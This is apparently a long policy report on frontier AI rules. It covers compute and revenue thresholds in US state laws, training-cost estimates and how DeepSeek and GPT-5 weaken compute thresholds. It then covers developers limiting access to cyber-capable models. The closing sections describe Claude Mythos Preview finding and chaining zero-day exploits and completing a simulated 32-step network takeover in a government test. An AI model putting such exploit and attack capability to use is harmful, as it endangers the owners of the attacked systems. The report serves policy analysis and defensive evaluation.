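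New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), the governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment, New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, replaces most of the original with California's wording. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement.

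Illinois followed with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026 according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), or on 7 July according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires large developers to undergo an annual audit by an independent third party.

| Measure | Compute line | Test of the developer's size | What crossing the line requires | Date of effect |
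|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | None | Reports to the federal government on training, security and test results | Signed October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26, combined with a training cost of $100 million | None | Stricter duties than SB 53 | None; vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Release reports and incident reports; large developers also publish a safety plan and assess risks | 1 January 2026 |
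| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Much the same as SB 53, with faster incident reports; large developers also file a disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | A separate class of large developers | Similar duties; large developers also undergo annual audits | 1 January 2027; safety plan and audits from 1 January 2028 |

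The state laws treat open and hosted models alike. In California and New York, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available for others to use, modify or copy, so publishing weights requires the same report as opening an API. Neither law has an exemption for open-source developers like the European one, and neither forbids publishing weights.

State legislatures have also kept the power to change the threshold. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training whether the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The department can only advise, whereas the European Commission can amend its own threshold by delegated act.

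### Whether federal law overrides the states

In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026), sought to take control of AI regulation from the states. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself; that takes an act of Congress or a valid federal rule based on one. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act little more than a week after the order, and Illinois passed its law in 2026. As of early December 2026, no federal law appears to have overridden any of the three state laws, although Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has drafted a federal bill.

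California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the state may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports in place of its own. New York allows the same substitution but requires copies of the federal reports. For now, the three laws are a de facto national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), because developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as elsewhere in the country.

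### What 10^26 operations cost

The cost of a training run depends on the rated speed of the chips, the share of that speed the run achieves (its utilisation) and the price of a chip for an hour:

cost = 10^26 / (rated speed × utilisation × 3,600) × hourly price

In 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calculated the cost of training a model with 10^25 or 10^26 operations on Nvidia's H100 chips in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* He assumed a rated speed of 2 × 10^15 operations per second per chip, 40% utilisation and a bulk price of $2 per chip-hour.

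(2 × 10^15) × 0.4 × 3,600 = 2.88 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour

10^26 / (2.88 × 10^18) ≈ 34.7 million chip-hours

34.7 million × $2 ≈ $69 million

The older A100 was cheaper to rent but much slower, and on Clark's assumptions the same run would have cost $119 million. He then added 50% for bugs and failed runs, bringing the H100 estimate to $104 million. The $100 million in SB 1047 was therefore close to what 10^26 operations cost at the time.

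Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, has a rated speed of about 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second at the same numerical precision. At 40% utilisation, the run would take 15.4 million chip-hours. Rental prices vary with the contract, but at an assumed $3 to $5 an hour the run would cost $46 million to $77 million, excluding any failed runs. The long-run trend gives a lower figure. If computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, as Heim and Koessler report, Clark's $69 million would have fallen to about $30 million after two and a half years. The B200 range is higher because it assumes a higher hourly price than Clark's estimate, which cancels much of the gain in speed.

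On either estimate, a company can cross the line for tens of millions of dollars. It would still need about 10,000 B200 chips for two months, which rules out hobbyists and most universities but not a well-funded start-up. Clark thought in 2024 that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single run. Kumar and Manning forecast that the number of models above 10^26 will rise steeply by 2028, though some companies will have made several of them.

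A threshold in dollars exempts larger and larger models as computing gets cheaper, whether or not they are safe. If 10^26 operations cost $30 million, then $100 million buys 3.3 × 10^26, so a law that applies only above both 10^26 operations and $100 million does not cover models between 10^26 and 3.3 × 10^26 operations. New York's original act had this design, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

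### Why the states added a revenue test

As large training runs get cheaper, a compute threshold covers more small companies, which the California legislature wanted to spare. The findings at the start of SB 53 state the aim of warning the public about risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A revenue test is also convenient because a company knows its previous year's revenue before it begins a training run, and the state can check the figure against ordinary accounts. Regulators still have no independent way to check a compute total. Because the test includes affiliates' revenue, a large group cannot avoid it by training a model through a small subsidiary.

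The revenue test is weak because revenue is a poor measure of how much a company can spend on AI. A laboratory with a billion dollars from investors and no product yet has almost no revenue. It could train a model well above 10^26 operations and still escape the heavier duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. New York's original act would have covered it. According to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, a developer counted as large if it had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. The act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million.

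The amendment dropped both provisions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that it also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for any later one. The changes gave companies nearly uniform rules across two large states, but removed the provisions best suited to covering a rich start-up or a distilled model.

The California legislature acknowledged in another SB 53 finding that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need more legislation.

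### Regulating the developer or the model

A revenue test moves the law partway towards regulating the company instead of the model. The policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan have argued for regulating the developer as an organisation. Several duties in SB 53 apply more naturally to a company than to a single model. A company uses its models internally before it releases them, and it needs good security and a way for employees to raise concerns whichever model it is training. A rule about the company would also still apply if the company shifted compute from training to inference. Bommasani and colleagues cite a precedent in banking law, under which the Federal Reserve more closely supervises American banks with at least $250 billion in assets.

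Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless advise against general tests of a developer's size. Such tests can miss small companies that build hugely influential and potentially risky models, as DeepSeek did in China. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were also fairly small by some ordinary measures, such as the number of employees. Size tests can also cover very large companies from other industries that are only trying out AI.

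They don't want a law to rely on training compute alone either, and accept it at most as an easy first filter. They see more promise in measuring what a model can do for laws meant to prevent misuse, and how many people depend on it for laws about widespread harm. Both measures come later than a compute estimate, and a developer can count users only after release. The developer of an open-weight model may never learn who its users are. Regulators also have to decide which capability tests to trust.

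If a firm with $50 million in revenue used 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model that could give expert help with a biological weapon, none of the three state laws would treat the model as a frontier model. The European Union would presume that the model had systemic risk if the firm offered it there, whatever the firm's revenue. If training took 2 × 10^26 operations, California would count the firm as a frontier developer but not a large one. The firm would have to publish the short release report and report incidents, but it would not have to assess the danger or publish a safety plan. SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so the firm would not face them even if it ignored the duties it did have. The amended RAISE Act limits its main penalties in the same way.

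A retailer with $20 billion in revenue might train a general model for customer service that turns out to be poor at biology and hacking. If the run stays below 10^26 operations, the state laws would not apply to the retailer, though a law based only on revenue would. Above 10^26, SB 53 requires the full safety plan, and the retailer has no right to argue that its model is harmless, as it would in Europe. Wrongly covering such a model imposes a moderate burden, because the plan can set modest precautions where the company's tests find little risk.

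Combining compute and revenue thresholds therefore handles the harmless model fairly well but the dangerous one badly. A capability test would classify both correctly if someone ran it. It seems reasonable to exempt a small firm from quarterly summaries and formal governance, but much less so to exempt it from testing a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, since the test would add little to that cost. The states could keep the revenue threshold for organisational duties and require a basic risk assessment from every developer above the compute threshold.

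### From a report to a ban

How much a badly placed threshold matters depends on what it triggers. Under Executive Order 14110, it triggered only reports, and the reporting section gave the government no power to stop a training run or a release, even if test results were alarming. A company with a harmless model lost some staff time, and the government learned about projects it might otherwise not have known about until they were announced.

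A published safety plan goes further because the law makes the company's promises enforceable. Under SB 53, a large developer chooses the capability thresholds and precautions in its plan, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation if the developer does not follow them. The developer can weaken the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. For a company that has just passed the revenue test, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The maximum European fine for such a company would be €15 million.

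The Illinois rules require audits by someone outside the company from 2028, though there may not be enough competent auditors by then. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the rules, which also cover the auditor's access and the publication of results. An earlier draft of SB 53 provided for audits too, but only from 2030, to give a young industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law left them out.

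*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how reporting could develop into licensing. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a structured argument that each run was acceptably safe, and eventually need government approval before starting, as they do for rocket launches. Regulators could later require a second approval before release, based on independent tests. Governments could enforce the scheme by denying advanced chips to companies that refused to take part.

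New York's disclosure statement is a little like a licence, in that a large developer may not operate without one, but the act mainly requires names, addresses, owners and contacts, and sets no safety standard that a developer must meet before filing. Real licensing would make errors more harmful. A compute threshold that wrongly included a harmless model would delay it, and before training the regulator would have only forecasts of the model's abilities to judge it by.

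Some proposed international agreements would ban training above a set amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set such a cap. The lowest cap is 10^24 FLOP, in a proposal that also caps post-training at 10^23 and would monitor training above 10^22. Another proposal caps training at 10^25 and sets no lower threshold for supervision. The other two cap it at 10^27 and would require a licence above 10^25.

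A cap of 10^24 operations would have allowed Meta to train the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 but not the 70-billion version, which took about 6 × 10^24. A cap of 10^27 would have allowed a run 26 times as large as the one for Llama 3.1 405B. The cap of 10^25 would ban training that the European Union allows but regulates.

Lower caps are also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centres with about 10,000 H100 chips or more by their cooling equipment, but a centre with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or a supermarket. On Clark's assumptions about speed and utilisation, 1,000 chips would reach 10^24 operations in about two weeks, while 10,000 would need roughly four years to reach 10^27. With deliberate concealment, even a centre of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice. Better algorithms make the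 problem worse because they reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model, so governments have to lower the cap towards training runs that inspectors cannot detect.

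## DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5: capable models that training compute ranks too low

Compute thresholds rely on the link between training compute and capability, but two releases show how weak that link can be. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V3, which beat Llama 3.1 405B on most tests with less than a tenth of the training compute. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks but probably took less compute to train.

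### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its pre-training compute was therefore

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

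DeepSeek's reported chip time is consistent with this estimate, though some people suspected the company of understating its costs. Pre-training took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, and Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* gives the H800's rated speed as 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second. To reach 10^25 FLOP in that time, the chips would have had to run at about 70% of their rated speed. Epoch AI calculates that they ran at about 23%, and attributes this low rate to the difficulty of moving data between chips in a mixture-of-experts model. The chip-hours also come from DeepSeek, so this check shows that the company's figures are consistent but doesn't independently confirm them. At $2 per chip-hour, pre-training cost $5.3 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

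The table compares V3 with three leading models of the time. DeepSeek ran all the tests itself. MMLU is a set of exam questions from many subjects, MATH-500 is a selection of competition math problems, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and SimpleQA tests factual recall.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 | about 3.8 × 10^25 | about 3.6 × 10^25 |
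| MMLU | 88.5% | 88.6% | 87.2% | 88.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 51.1% | 49.9% | 65.0% |
| MATH-500 | 90.2% | 73.8% | 74.6% | 78.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.5% | 28.4% | 33.4% | 36.3% |
| SimpleQA | 24.9% | 17.1% | 38.2% | 28.4% |

The comparison with Llama is the most reliable, because Meta published the details needed to calculate its training compute. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* inferred the compute figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the models' test scores. This method relies on compute predicting test scores, so the figures can't be used to test whether it does. When Epoch AI tried the method on models whose compute it knew, the average error was a factor of 2.2. For DeepSeek-V2, V3's predecessor, the estimate was 4.6 times too high, so the method can be far off for an unusually efficient model.

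Llama was still slightly better at predicting text, the skill that pre-training directly improves. Before post-training, its loss on a standard text collection was 0.542 bits per byte, against 0.548 for V3. But V3 was well ahead on mathematics and code, which matter more to somebody worried about misuse.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built by further training the V3 base model. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares R1 with OpenAI's o1, using scores that OpenAI had published. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1, but o1 led on GPQA Diamond by 75.7% to 71.5%. By Epoch AI's count, o1 won six of the eleven tests for which both had scores. Epoch AI thinks o1 was probably the better model overall, because developers tend to publish comparisons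 that favor their own products. On 24 January the two models tied for first place on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, after an adjustment for writing style.

Training R1 took another 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, about 5% of what V3 had taken. Before DeepSeek published that figure, Epoch AI had estimated that the main reinforcement-learning phase used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming the model generated roughly 520 million practice answers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports settings that imply only about 5.3 million, so the estimate was probably much too high. Even if R1 had taken twice Epoch's estimate, V3 and R1 together would have used about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the European threshold.

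Neither model would therefore be presumed to have systemic risk under the AI Act or count as a frontier model under the American state laws. The test scores do not establish that either model was dangerous, since skill at competition mathematics is only indirect evidence of skill at designing a weapon. But the European presumption covered Llama 3.1 405B and not a model that was more capable by most of the available measures.

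### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI has not published the figures needed to do a similar calculation for GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-4.5 very likely used more training compute than GPT-5, although the exact amounts are uncertain. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each earlier generation. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training compute, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

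Epoch AI attributes the reversal to the methods behind reasoning models, which made extra post-training unusually productive. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training would give equal performance after $20 million of pre-training.

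OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, because larger models are slower to run in post-training experiments, good practice problems take a long time to design, and competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in coding. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. The estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

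Such a change could also affect which legal thresholds a model crosses. At Clark's 2024 price of $69 million for 10^26 operations, the illustration's $202 million buys about 2.9 × 10^26 operations and its $22 million about 3.2 × 10^25. On those figures, the large model would be above the American threshold and the equally good small one below it, while both would be above the European threshold. Outsiders cannot say with confidence where GPT-4.5 itself falls, but Epoch AI's estimate from test scores, 6.4 × 10^25, would put it below the American threshold as well.

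### Why less training compute can produce a better model

Better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same amount of compute. In each layer of V3 that uses experts, one shared expert processes every token, and the model selects eight of the 256 others for each token. V3 can therefore store a great deal without using all of it for every token. DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict more than one token ahead. In a trial on a 229-billion-parameter model, this raised the score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 44.5% to 53.7% with the same training data, though the MMLU score fell slightly. According to Epoch AI, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 took about twice as much compute as V3 and did much worse, mainly because it lacked such improvements. DeepSeek may also have had better data.

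V3's price was low partly because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster than the usual 16-bit ones. This does not affect V3's compute total, because a compute threshold counts both kinds of operation equally.

Distillation allows a small model to benefit from compute that somebody spent on a larger one. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning solutions from an R1 training checkpoint, to fine-tune six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that they outperformed the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of those models. Epoch AI puts the examples at about 6.4 billion tokens, so three passes through them with the 70-billion-parameter Llama would take

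3 × 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (6.4 × 10^9) ≈ 8 × 10^21 FLOP

or roughly 0.1% of what that model had taken to pre-train. V3's post-training also drew on reasoning examples from an early version of R1. Researchers at OpenAI reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models too, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The AI Act's total includes the compute used to generate synthetic data but does not clearly include the compute used to train the model that generated it. Epoch AI treats that as an open question of measurement.

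Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding good answers. For R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, DeepSeek had the model write 16 answers to each problem and used software to check them. For each answer i with reward r_i, the software then calculated

A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

and adjusted the weights to make answers with a positive A_i more likely. If four of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Nobody has to write out a model solution, so the method suits any task that software can mark. R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training, which took 101,000 chip-hours, about 4% of V3's pre-training time.

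The AI Act counts this compute, but a small addition can make a model much more capable while barely changing the total. Another company could have downloaded V3's weights and done the same training. Under the one-third rule, that company would not normally become the provider of a new model.

The model can also use more inference compute. A reasoning model does this by writing more before it answers, and a user can do it by asking for many answers and keeping the best or the most common one. When DeepSeek took the most common of several answers from R1-Zero, its AIME score rose from 77.9% to 86.7% with no change to the weights. By the usual estimate of two operations for each active parameter, a thousand answers of 10,000 tokens each would take about

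2 × (37 × 10^9) × 10^7 ≈ 7 × 10^17 FLOP

Long texts add to this, but the total would still be less than a millionth of V3's pre-training compute. A law that counts only training compute treats a user who asks for one answer the same as a user who asks for a thousand.

These causes often combine. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train because it is small. In DeepSeek's comparison, it scored 63.6% on AIME, against 9.3% for GPT-4o.

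### How quickly a threshold ages

Suppose that the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year. An ability that first took C_0 operations will need, after t years,

C(t) = C_0 / r^t

If the ability first needed 10^25 FLOP and efficiency improves threefold a year, three years later it needs

10^25 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it needs only

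10^25 / 6^3 ≈ 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP

At Clark's 2024 prices, the original run would cost about $6.9 million and the later ones about $260,000 and $32,000, even if chips got no cheaper. In the sixfold case, the model would fall below the Commission's usual minimum of 10^23 FLOP for a general-purpose model. The rules might then impose no duties on a model whose abilities once justified the strictest ones.

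Estimates of the real rate differ a lot. The research cited by the Institute for Law & AI found a doubling every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to how well more than 200 language models predicted standard texts. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction a year. The 95% interval ran from five to 14 months, or from 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Over three years, the compute for an ability that first took 10^25 FLOP would fall to about 1.7 × 10^24 at the slow end and 7 × 10^22 at the fast end.

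How well a model predicts text is a poor guide to its practical skill, as the comparison between V3 and Llama showed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) combines results from many tests into one scale of capability, which can be used to compare how much compute models of different dates needed to reach the same level. The paper's estimates of efficiency gains are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

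Estimates of how fast training efficiency improves depend as much on the choice of models as on the choice of test. V3, released five months after Llama 3.1 405B, did at least as well on most tests with about 11.5 times less compute. Over a year, that rate would give an improvement of more than 300-fold, which is not believable for the whole field. Llama was inefficient for its date and V3 was efficient, so the comparison mixes progress over time with differences between developers. Regulators probably need estimates based on each year's most efficient models rather than typical ones, since a threshold fails as soon as one developer can build a model with a dangerous ability using less compute than the threshold.

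### The case against relying on training compute

The computer scientist Sara Hooker had already argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds in their current form are shortsighted and likely to fail. She considers the relationship between compute and risk highly uncertain and quick to change, because developers can also improve a model through better data, further training and more computation during use. She also thinks policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. A fixed legal threshold depends on predicting that something important changes at about 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Hooker recommends adjusting thresholds as the field changes and measuring risk by combining compute with other evidence.

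Researchers disagree about how far to take this criticism. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) finds no scientific consensus on compute thresholds. Some researchers, including Heim and Koessler, support them if governments design them well. Others accept them only alongside measures that track risk more closely. He places Hooker among those who consider thresholds poor proxies for risk and would avoid them.

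In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on AI risk, distinguishes two ways developers might use much more inference. If they use it mainly when customers run the model, capability depends on how much somebody pays for each task, and governance based on training compute stops working. The same weights could be harmless with a budget of $1 and dangerous with a budget of $10,000. Ord also sees some safety benefits in this case, because published or stolen weights matter less if only a rich organisation can afford to run the model at full strength.

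Developers might instead use inference inside the laboratory, as DeepSeek did when R1-Zero generated millions of practice answers. A developer could have a model use a lot of compute to solve problems slowly, train it to produce the same answers quickly, and repeat the process with the improved model. Ord finds the consequences less clear in this case. They could range from renewed growth through training to a form of recursive self-improvement. A compute threshold works better for this use of inference, because a regulator can count generating the practice answers as part of training.

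*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) extends the argument to other changes after training. Developers can embed a modest model in software that gives it tools and memory, so that part of the resulting ability comes from the software. They can also compress a capable model until it runs on consumer hardware. Ansari concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, and points out that neither the AI Act's threshold nor the one in Executive Order 14110 applied any duty to inference. In his example, an ability needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass, but only 10^24 in one that makes up the difference with computation during use. He cites no evidence for these numbers, so they are only illustrative.

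Ansari also reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models and finds that commercial providers already have the basic technology for 15 of them. However, he rates none as adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. The controls therefore work best with a cooperative company and an ordinary customer. They offer little help with a model like V3, which anybody with enough hardware can run without a provider. Despite his criticism of training thresholds, Ansari would keep them as an initial screen.

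### How far the replies succeed

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that better efficiency has two effects. More people can train a model of a given ability, and developers who already had a large amount of compute can train a better one. Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year and the largest training runs grow fourfold. After three years, a developer still using 10^25 operations can train a model that would once have taken 2.7 × 10^26. A developer that started at the same level and kept up with the largest runs uses 6.4 × 10^26 operations, equivalent to 1.7 × 10^28 at the original efficiency. New abilities therefore tend to appear first in models from the largest runs, which regulators can identify with a compute threshold, and later in models trained with less compute.

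DeepSeek's releases fit this account fairly well. R1 matched an ability that OpenAI had already demonstrated, and Epoch AI judged DeepSeek to be about six months behind the leading American laboratories. GPT-5 is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI had plenty of compute and still built its best model with a smaller training run. Epoch AI notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. In that period, the models trained with the most compute were often not the most capable.

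Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. By one estimate, compute for reasoning post-training was growing tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, and developers would then have to increase their total training compute to keep improving at the same rate. This makes it plausible that compute and capability will rise together again, but it depends on developers finding enough good practice problems. The reply of Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore holds as a tendency over several years, though it does not justify treating a model with three times the compute of another as more dangerous.

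Governments can also change the threshold, as the AI Act allows, which answers the part of Hooker's criticism about thresholds becoming outdated. If efficiency improved threefold a year and the Commission wanted to keep covering the same abilities, it would have to lower the threshold from 10^25 to about 3.3 × 10^24 after one year, almost exactly the compute used for V3. The lower threshold would also cover many less efficient models with much weaker abilities. Models trained in the same year would still differ in efficiency wherever the threshold was set, so that part of Hooker's objection still holds. Ord's objection also holds, because a lower training threshold still does not account for how much computation people will use to run the model.

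The most convincing defence of compute thresholds is that an initial filter can miss some models if another test catches them. Bommasani suggests thresholds based jointly on compute and test results. If a model had to exceed both limits, V3's small training run would exempt it however well it scored, so a high score would have to be enough on its own. The AI Act roughly allows this, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 based on its capabilities or reach. The American state laws have no such route for a model below 10^26.

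The second test has to allow for inference as well. An evaluator who asks for one short answer may miss an ability that appears with long reasoning or many attempts, so a reassuring result applies only up to the amount of computation the evaluator used. For open-weight models, the test also has to happen before release. The Commission can designate a hosted model months after release and still have the provider add safeguards for every user. DeepSeek had already published V3's weights by the time most outsiders could test the model, so a designation would have come too late to do the same.

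## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: access limited by the developer

A developer that hosts its model can respond to a worrying test result by limiting who may use it. Anthropic did so in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which it offered only to selected organisations that protect important software. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public but limited its most advanced hacking capabilities to a small group of vetted users. Both companies based these restrictions on what the model could do, not on how much compute they had used to train it.

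### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, which gave defenders access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic had used it over the previous few weeks to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's own developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, although automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times. In Linux, the model worked out by itself how to combine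 several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. Developers had fixed the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

Attackers could use the same skill, and Anthropic had no safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs. It therefore did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It intended to test new safeguards on a weaker model and eventually release models of this class more widely. Meanwhile, defenders could fix flaws before other developers' models gave attackers similar abilities.

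Anthropic gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could scan their own code and open-source code, and test their systems with simulated attacks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

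In an update on 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the partners' findings were still secret because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, so outsiders could not check the total.

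Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed 1,587 as real flaws and judged 1,094, or 62% of those checked, to be high or critical. Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 530 serious flaws, of which 75 had been fixed. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write fixes fast enough.

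Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing on 2 June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they are based in more than 15 countries and work in industries such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements before it gained access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

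A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, and offered the users of Mythos Preview a less restricted model, Mythos 5. The US government later ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Fable 5 blocked some risky requests about hacking and biology and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

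### The British test of Mythos Preview

Independent evidence for limiting access came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, from first exploring the network to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of a set of expert-level puzzles that test particular hacking skills. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

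The simulated network was an easier target than a well-run real one because nobody was defending it, it lacked common security software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack a small, weakly defended company once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defences. That is still a strong reason to limit access, because many organisations are weakly defended. The cost would not have deterred many criminals. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt, which would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at the prices Anthropic set for partners, depending on the mix of input and output.

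In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation that the April version had been unable to finish. By then, AISI found, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could finish The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, matching Mythos Preview's April score within weeks. GPT-5.5 was also a hosted model, and OpenAI relaxed its safeguards only for vetted defenders, so the ability had spread to a second company without becoming freely available.

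### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI sets capability thresholds for its models in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber abilities. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

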